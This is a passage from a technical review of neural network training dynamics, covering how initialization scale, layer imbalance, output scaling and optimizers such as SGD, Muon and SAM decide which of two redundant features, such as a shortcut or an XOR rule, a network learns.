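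The experiments also provide some evidence that rich networks rely on the same features from one seed to the next. When two rich networks were trained independently on these three data sets, the less accurate one also made 93% to 97% of the more accurate one's mistakes. Their outputs within each class had a correlation above 0.99. When the second network was trained without the directions the first had used, the overlap in mistakes was only 79% to 89%. All the networks received the same fixed ResNet outputs, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that whole ResNets can learn different features from different seeds.

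### Directions settle before sizes grow

Later work explains how finite networks starting from small weights end up with so few directions. While the output is near zero, the neurons don't affect one another. Each neuron's direction changes at a rate that depends on a/‖w‖, the ratio of its output weight to the length of its input weight vector. A smaller α leaves this ratio unchanged but, as in the diagonal network, lengthens the initial plateau, so neurons have time to turn before they reach ordinary size. This process is called early alignment. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) illustrates it with a small network whose neurons settle into a few directions while the output is still almost zero.

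The directions come from a function of the data,

G(w) = the average of y · ReLU(w·x).

For an input direction of length 1, |G| sets the percentage growth rate of neurons pointing that way. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved that as α approaches zero, neurons in the directions with the largest |G| outgrow all the others. Unlike the proof by Morwani and colleagues, theirs doesn't require linearly separable data. It uses a very close smooth approximation to ReLU. With enough neurons, the data therefore determine which features lead.

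For the XOR data with a shortcut, we can work out the maximum of G. The shortcut direction has G = ½ − λ. The best direction that uses XOR also includes some of the shortcut when λ is below ¼, and has

G = √(1/8 + (¼ − λ)²).

For a perfect shortcut, the two values are 0.50 and 0.43. They are equal at λ = 1/8, where the shortcut is right 87.5% of the time. If the shortcut is less reliable than that, a sufficiently wide network whose initial weights are close enough to zero should learn the XOR direction first.

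The small difference in growth rates and the network's width both limit this result in practice. Suppose the shortcut is perfect and neurons in both directions start at the same size. When the shortcut reaches ordinary size, the XOR neuron's contribution is still about 29% of the shortcut neuron's at α = 0.01, and 0.7% at α = 10⁻⁸. Width matters because the shortcut direction remains a local maximum of G for every λ below ½, so it can attract neurons even when the XOR direction would grow faster. With 100 inputs and λ between 0.125 and 0.28, a typical neuron turns to the shortcut, so the network would need enough neurons for a few to start unusually close to the XOR direction.

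The number of training examples matters too. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) studies a linear rule with noisy labels. With few examples, G can have many stationary directions, about 2ⁿ for n examples at right angles to one another, but with many examples only two remain in this model, one for each sign of the output weight. The paper proves that with more than about d³ log d examples and α below about 1/d, the network converges to an almost linear function at any width.

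In this case the network never fits the label noise, so part of the residual remains. A wide enough network could fit the noise, but after early alignment no neurons point in the directions needed. Early alignment can therefore prevent a network from learning a pattern that would reduce the remaining residual, which is useful here because the pattern is noise.

The experiment used Gaussian inputs and less restrictive starting weights than the theorem assumes. With five inputs and 10,000 neurons, the network stopped fitting the noise at around 3,000 training examples. At 5,000 examples, 91% of the neurons lay close to the line of the best linear solution, compared with 31% at 500.

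Even when the data fix the directions, the seed still determines how much each neuron contributes. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, proved this for a linear rule without noise. From small enough weights, SGD turns every neuron to one of two opposite directions, although networks with four or more neurons have infinitely many other exact solutions. Neurons that share a direction then contribute in proportion to

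(|a| + b)²,

where b is the starting component of the input weights in that direction. If two neurons have the same size and one starts 60 degrees away while the other starts 120 degrees away, they contribute in the ratio 9 to 1. The whole network approximates the same function either way.

For an error of order ε, their theorem also requires starting weights of order ε² and a number of examples of order d/ε², ignoring logarithms and the effect of width. Halving the error therefore requires weights about four times smaller and about four times as many examples. These results are all for two-layer networks. The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes extending early alignment to deeper ReLU networks as a wide-open problem.

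### Lower strength or higher power

A feature's complexity could act like a lower signal strength and slow its growth by a fixed factor, or it could act like extra layers and make the growth rate depend more steeply on the feature's own weights. Which of these happens depends on the regime and the activation function.

In the lazy regime, a network treats a more complex feature like a weaker simple one. Morwani and colleagues give a formula for the NTK of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network. For inputs with d coordinates of ±1, expanding it for nearly orthogonal inputs gives each coordinate an eigenvalue of about 1 and each product of two coordinates, which is their XOR, an eigenvalue of about 3/(πd). With 100 coordinates, a lazy network therefore learns XOR about 105 times more slowly than a linear feature with the same correlation. If XOR and a linear shortcut both predict the label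 perfectly, XOR supplies about 1% of the prediction under squared error, the same share as a linear feature a tenth of the shortcut's size. In a wide network, the random seed has almost no influence on this split.

Lazy networks also need more data for complex rules. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies a task related to XOR, in which a network decides whether two symbols are the same. Its bound for lazy networks suggests that the number of different training symbols may have to grow as the square of the input dimension. In the experiments, networks needed more training data as training became less rich.

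A rich two-layer ReLU network is a mixed case because the two features follow different growth laws at first and the same law later. While neurons are still turning, the growth rate of the XOR component depends on its current size, unlike that of the shortcut, so XOR has a steeper growth law and starts late. Once neurons have aligned, both features grow exponentially, with XOR at a lower rate. A smaller α then makes the faster-growing shortcut win more reliably, just as a smaller α favored the faster of two linear features in the diagonal network.

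More complex rules get a smaller initial push. According to Qiu and colleagues' formulas, each additional input in a parity divides this push by about √n, where n is the total number of inputs. When n is 100, a shortcut that uses two fewer inputs than the reliable feature gets the larger initial push if its correlation with the label is above about 0.01. But the number of inputs a rule uses doesn't fully measure its complexity. Qiu and colleagues also tested "staircase" functions, in which a network can learn a short product first and build longer ones from it. On these functions, the network learned the shortcut and the reliable feature at the same time, although the reliable feature used twice as many inputs.

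With a smooth activation, a rule's complexity has an effect like that of an extra layer. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that many smooth activations are approximately linear near zero, so neurons first turn toward the average of each input multiplied by its label. For XOR with a shortcut, that average is 1 − 2λ in the shortcut's direction and zero in every other direction.

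XOR enters only through the activation's curvature. Take an activation close to z + ½z² for small z, such as a rescaled version of the common SiLU function. A neuron's output then contains the terms

a w₃ x₃ and a w₁w₂ x₁x₂.

The shortcut depends on a product of two weights and XOR on a product of three. If all these weights start at size α with suitable signs, the plateau lasts about ln(1/α)/(1 − 2λ) units of time for the shortcut and about 1/α for XOR. The network learns the shortcut first if the shortcut's correlation, 1 − 2λ, exceeds about α ln(1/α), which is 0.05 at α = 0.01 and 0.001 at α = 0.0001. If the shortcut is perfect and its weights start at α = 0.0001, the XOR weights would have to start about a thousand times larger for the network to learn XOR first.

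With small starting weights, a simple feature therefore almost always beats a complex one in such a network, even when the simple feature is only weakly correlated with the label. But suppose both features are complex, such as −x₁x₂ and −x₃x₄, and both equal the label on every training example. Each depends on a product of three weights, so which one wins can depend on the seed, and reducing α doesn't change the odds.

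## Networks in practice: layer balance, output scale and optimizer

Most of the calculations so far assume that one number, α, sets the scale of every layer and that training follows gradient flow. In practice, layers start at different scales, and optimizers take large, noisy or rescaled steps. Each of these differences can change which feature wins and how much the outcome depends on the random seed.

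### Unequal layers in a ReLU network

In the diagonal network, very unequal layers led to lazy training whichever layer started larger. In ReLU networks it matters which layer is larger, as Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) found in *Get rich quick*. Let a hidden neuron have output weight h and a vector of input weights w, and let the two layers have learning rates η_h and η_w. Gradient flow then keeps

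λ = η_w h² − η_h ‖w‖²

constant. This is the imbalance from the earlier two-neuron linear network, with the learning rates included. If λ is positive, the input weights learn faster, which Kunin and colleagues call an upstream initialization. If λ is negative, the output weight learns faster, and they call the initialization downstream.

When the learning rates are equal, a neuron turns at a speed proportional to h/‖w‖, as in early alignment. In one experiment, a ReLU network with 50 hidden neurons learned to imitate a network with three. Three of the runs started with h‖w‖ = 0.01 but split it differently between the layers. With h ≈ 1 and ‖w‖ ≈ 0.01, neurons could turn 100 times as fast as in the balanced network, and they lined up closely with the three target directions. With the two sizes reversed, they turned at a hundredth of the balanced network's speed and did not line up. In a version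 with 100 inputs, test error averaged over 16 seeds was lowest for upstream networks with a small overall scale.

A linear network does not benefit from an upstream start because all its neurons respond to every input, so small changes in the weights leave its sensitivities almost fixed. In a ReLU network, if a neuron's input weight vector is very short, a tiny change can completely alter its direction. The neuron then responds to different inputs, so the network learns new features even though its weights have hardly moved.

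Rich training of this kind doesn't necessarily amplify an early lead. When the learning rates are equal, the formulas imply that the size m of a neuron's contribution grows at a rate proportional to √(λ² + 4m²). In a balanced neuron this is 2m, so the growth is exponential. In a strongly upstream neuron it is close to λ whatever the value of m, so a small lead stays small. If two redundant features depend on separate neurons, an upstream network should therefore split the prediction between them more evenly than a balanced network that starts equally close to zero, though Kunin and colleagues did not test this.

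They tested the effect of layer balance on practical tasks by shrinking the first layer's starting weights. In networks without normalization layers, they enlarged the last layer's weights by the same factor to keep the initial output unchanged.

- In LeNet-5, a small image network trained on MNIST, changing the balance could increase or decrease how far the NTK moved. The movement came mainly from changes in which neurons were active.
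- In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, smaller starting filters became smoother and easier to interpret. Test accuracy was about the same.
- On an artificial task with a hierarchy of features, upstream networks needed fewer training examples.
- On modular arithmetic, a one-layer transformer learned to generalize sooner after memorizing its training data. Shrinking only the embeddings, which contain less than 6% of the weights, was enough.

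None of these experiments includes two features that compete to predict the same label.

### Varying the output scale

An experimenter can divide the network's output by a number γ instead of shrinking the starting weights. In an L-layer network without bias terms, this is equivalent to setting α = γ^(−1/L), apart from a change in the units of time. A γ of 1,000 corresponds to α = 0.1 with three layers, but to about 0.5 with ten.

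In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) varied γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ in fully connected networks, convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers. They trained on MNIST- and CIFAR-style images and on TinyImageNet, using new or heavily altered images at each step to keep overfitting from confounding the results.

At small γ, the networks were lazy and their loss fell without a plateau. At large γ, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, sometimes in several steps. The time until the first drop grew in proportion to γ. During the plateau, the networks' internal activity was already aligning with the labels. Sequential learning therefore appears in realistic networks, including transformers, as well as in linear ones.

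Accuracy rose with γ and then levelled off, if training lasted long enough. With too little training, the networks with the largest γ did worse. Earlier studies that trained repeatedly on a fixed data set found that performance fell at large γ, so the benefit of a very rich start may depend on a constant supply of new data.

The learning rate has to change with γ. Atanasov and colleagues explain this with a chain of L equal weights that learns one example. For large γ, the sharpness at the solution is proportional to γ^(−2/L), so the learning rate η can't exceed about γ^(2/L). But the plateau lasts about γ/η steps, so finishing it within T steps requires η to be at least about γ/T. Both conditions can hold only if γ is below about T^(L/(L−2)), which in terms of the starting weights means

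α > T^(−1/(L−2)), ignoring constants.

If training is limited to a million steps, the smallest usable α is about 10⁻⁶ with three layers, 0.001 with four and 0.18 with ten. A deep network without skip connections therefore can't start very close to zero and still finish training in an ordinary number of steps.

Chance can still decide the winner despite this limit. If two tied features are in balanced ten-layer chains with starting weights of 0.18, and one chain has a 1% head start, then by the earlier formula that chain ends up with more than 99.99% of the prediction. The individual weights are not especially small, but their product is only about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

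Large steps may counteract this. Atanasov and colleagues found that the sharpness rose to about 2/η as the plateau ended. In Kim and Lee's networks, large steps began to rebalance the pathways at that level, but Atanasov and colleagues did not check whether rebalancing took place in theirs.

They also compared the outputs of pairs of trained networks. By the end of training, rich networks (those with large γ) mostly agreed with one another but not with lazy networks. This agreement doesn't show that the rich networks used the same features, because redundant features give the same answers unless the test images put them in conflict.

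### When training erases the starting scale

Under gradient flow, the starting weights can affect the solution no matter how long training continues. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much of this effect remains after practical training. They trained networks from a range of starting scales, averaged the test accuracy over seeds at each scale, and took the difference between the highest and lowest averages. They call this difference initialization memory.

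The main experiments used ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with 25 initial weight scales from 0.1 to 2.5 times a reference value and ten seeds for each. Training lasted 300 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.001. With plain SGD and batches of 128 images, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every network fitted more than 99.5% of its training data. Extending training to 5,000 epochs barely changed the difference.

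The Adam optimizer, which adjusts each weight's step size separately, reduced the difference from 26.5 to 4.3 percentage points. Muon, which rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole, reduced it to 4.0.

SGD also erased the starting scale when its steps were larger or noisier. Das and colleagues propose measuring time as the sum of η²/b over all steps, where b is the batch size. The table applies this formula to their settings for 300 epochs, ignoring the gradual reduction in learning rate.

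| Batch size | Learning rate | Sum of η²/b | Spread in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 470 | 4.5 |

The spread stays above 20 points while the sum is well below 1, and falls below 10 once the sum reaches about 5. In the 5,000-epoch run the sum reached only 0.012, which explains why longer training did not help.

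Weight decay works faster, on a timescale set by the sum of the learning rate times the decay coefficient. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, the spread was 17.4 points when this sum was 0.94 and less than 1 point when it was 4.7. A standard recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation reached 94.2% accuracy with no measurable spread.

In a linear network with two weights, gradient flow conserves the imbalance between the weights, but weight decay shrinks it exponentially, and the finite steps of SGD shrink it more slowly. Das and colleagues present these timescales as a guide for real networks, not as a theorem.

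Their networks also use batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activity to a standard size. Making the weights of such a layer 25 times larger leaves its output unchanged but makes each gradient step 625 times smaller relative to the weights. Therefore, the starting scale in these experiments acts partly as a learning rate and differs from α in the earlier models.

What a network learns can depend on its seed even when it doesn't depend on its initial scale, as in deep chains that start near zero. In that case, accuracy averaged over seeds would show no dependence on initialization. So although the standard recipe removes the effect of scale on accuracy, networks trained from different seeds may still learn different features.

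### Muon and sequential learning

Muon gives every singular direction in a weight matrix's update the same strength, so it removes the differences in gradient size that make strong features grow faster.

*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) works out the consequences for linear networks. In a two-layer network trained on the full data set at every step, all the patterns grow at the same speed until each reaches its target strength s*, at a time of about 2√s*. A pattern of strength 0.5 is therefore complete at time 1.4, before a pattern of strength 1, which is complete at time 2.0. By contrast, under gradient flow from small weights, the stronger pattern is complete first.

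Small batches change this because they make the gradient noisy. Muon then responds to the sign of the gradient plus noise. If the noise is large, a weak gradient gives the right sign only slightly more often than the wrong one, while a stronger gradient gives it more reliably. The average step becomes proportional to the gradient again, and a pattern's strength s follows

ds/dt = s^(1−1/L) (s* − s)

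in suitable units of time. With two layers, the order returns only weakly. By this equation, a pattern of strength 0.5 has already reached 74% of its target when one of strength 1 reaches 90%. In the earlier two-layer network under gradient flow, the corresponding figure was 12% at σ²w = 0.001. With more layers, the separation grows toward that of two-layer gradient flow.

Jacobs and Burkholz also studied diagonal networks. In these networks, Muon without momentum reduces to sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount. They proved that with strong noise and balanced starting weights close to zero, training selects the solution with the smallest sum of |wᵢ|^(1+1/L). For two redundant features, the contributions are then proportional to a₁^(L+1) and a₂^(L+1). Without noise, both coefficients grow equally, so the contributions are in the ratio a₁ to a₂.

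| Sign descent from weights near zero | Share of stronger feature (δ = 0.1) | δ needed for a 90% share |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch, any depth | 53% | 0.89 |
| Strong noise, two layers | 58% | 0.52 |
| Strong noise, 20 layers | 90% | 0.10 |

These thresholds don't depend on the seed when α is small enough. Every weight grows additively rather than in proportion to its current size, so a head start never compounds. If the weaker feature's weights start at 0.02 and the stronger one's at 0.01, the share in the second row falls by less than one percentage point. Under gradient flow with three or more layers, the weaker feature wins with the same twofold head start unless δ is at least 0.5. So whether depth leaves the winner to chance depends on the optimizer.

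Experiments support the claim that noise affects which solution training reaches. In a 20-layer diagonal network, full-batch sign descent spread the prediction over many coefficients, while sign descent with small batches or added noise recovered the five that mattered. In larger networks, Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank, which estimates how many patterns a weight matrix uses. Smaller batches gave lower effective ranks in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They also did so in a language model with 162 million weights, but quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. Neither of these two experiments on larger networks tracked competing features.

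### A digit and a pixel

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested two redundant features directly. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that depended on the digit, so both the digit's shape and the pixel predicted the label. After training a convolutional network, they tested it on images with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

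Trained on the same images, the network relied mainly on the digit with SGD and mainly on the pixel with Muon. The SGD network used the digit almost alone for much of training, while the Muon network began to use both features early.

Dragutinović and colleagues then varied the pixel's brightness and recorded each network's best accuracy on images without the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. This fits the idea that SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helps only if that feature is the one the user wants. The best accuracy during training is an optimistic measure, because a user would have to know when to stop training to get it.

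Muon also affected competition between pathways. In a version of the routing task from the neural race with seven input and seven output domains, the network trained on only 14 of the 49 pairs. SGD learned a shared representation that worked on the other pairs. A simplified Muon without momentum fitted the training pairs separately and failed on the rest. It did so even when trained on batches, so batch noise alone doesn't always restore the solution that SGD finds.

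Transformers showed a similar difference. Dragutinović and colleagues proved that in a simplified attention model, gradient descent learns attention heads one at a time, while a simplified version of Muon learns them together. In their experiments, a two-layer transformer generalized to related but unseen data when trained with SGD but not when trained with Muon.

### The half of the image that networks ignore

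A network can ignore a more complex feature even when it is plainly visible. In 2020, Shah and colleagues built a task in which each image joined a handwritten MNIST digit to a CIFAR photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026), every network Shah and colleagues trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change the prediction.

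Larger networks, regularization, training on deliberately altered images and ensembles did not help. All the networks apparently learned the same feature, unlike in the multi-view model, so averaging them added nothing. The digit appears to win deterministically, as expected when a simple feature competes with one that needs much more computation.

Yunis got a four-layer network to use the photograph. After training, he split each weight matrix into singular patterns and stored the three strongest input directions. He then trained a new network from random weights, removing those directions from its weights and gradients. After each round, he added the new network's strongest directions to the list.

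He swapped the digits or the photographs between classes, keeping the labels fixed, to see which half a network used. In the first rounds, swapping digits caused errors on nearly 100% of images, while swapping photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping photographs caused errors on more than 60%. The networks were therefore able to use the photographs, but the digits had prevented them from doing so. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell in the later rounds because the photographs are harder to classify.

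Training with Muon did not make the network use the photographs. Muon gives all the patterns in an update equal strength, which can help the network learn from a faint pixel, but a feature that takes several layers to extract may not yet form a usable pattern in the gradient.

The method did not scale well. In ResNets trained on small ImageNet pictures, the features of an ensemble made by removing directions gave 30.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 29.8% for an ordinary ensemble. Yunis suspects that the networks rebuilt the same features in a different arrangement of weights. Penalizing similarity between the networks' internal activity raised accuracy to 35.7%, but the same penalty did not improve language models.

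### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for flat minima, can reverse the order in which a network uses features. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss most, then uses the gradient there to update the original weights. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, analysed this reversal in diagonal networks trained on a classification loss, mostly with a single example.

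In the usual version, ρ is the total length of the move. A two-layer network then relies on weaker features first and shifts to stronger ones later. A larger α also shifts reliance toward the stronger features. The reason is that SAM moves the weights of strong features further, because their gradients are larger. When both layers start equal, a feature of strength a grows at a percentage rate proportional to

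a(1 − ρa/N),

where N is the length of the gradient before multiplication by the residual. N is small when the weights are small. For features of strength 2 and 1, the weaker one does better until N exceeds 3ρ, after which the stronger one grows faster. A large α can put N above this level from the start. If the network eventually fits the data, its long-run solution is the same as under gradient descent, but training may stop before it gets there.

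A second version moves every weight by ρ, which makes the effect of depth explicit. If all the layers of a feature start at the same positive value uᵢ(0), Moon and colleagues proved that with three or more layers, feature 1 wins if

a₁(u₁(0) − ρ)^(L−2) > a₂(u₂(0) − ρ)^(L−2),

provided that both features start above ρ. A feature that starts below ρ can't win. This is the winning condition for deep chains with ρ subtracted from the starting weights, so α no longer cancels.

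For example, suppose L = 3, ρ = 0.1, the stronger feature is twice as strong as the weaker one, and the weaker feature's weights start 1.5 times as large as the stronger feature's. Under gradient flow, the stronger feature wins at any small α. Under this version of SAM, it wins only if its weights start above 0.2. If they start closer to zero, the weaker feature wins, whereas in a two-layer network under gradient flow, starting closer to zero favors the stronger feature.

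### The threshold remains unmeasured

None of the studies cited here varies the initialization scale of a practical network and counts how often each of two redundant features wins across seeds. The thresholds in δ come from small models, and the experiments on real networks measure other things, such as accuracy, movement of the NTK or effective rank. The digit-and-pixel experiment comes closest, because it varies one feature's strength and tests images in which the features conflict. Repeating it at several values of α with many seeds would measure the threshold directly. Showing with 95% confidence that the weaker feature wins on fewer than 1% of seeds would take about 300 runs in which it never wins.

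The same gap exists for language models. Das and colleagues cite evidence that seeds affect both pretraining and fine-tuning, but leave those settings to future work. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so a feature's head start depends mainly on what the network has already learned, as in Lim and colleagues' experiment with dogs and cats. An experimenter could still vary how lazy fine-tuning is by subtracting the network's output before fine-tuning and rescaling the difference, as with γ. The experiment would need to repeat both pretraining and fine-tuning with different seeds to measure how much depends on chance.
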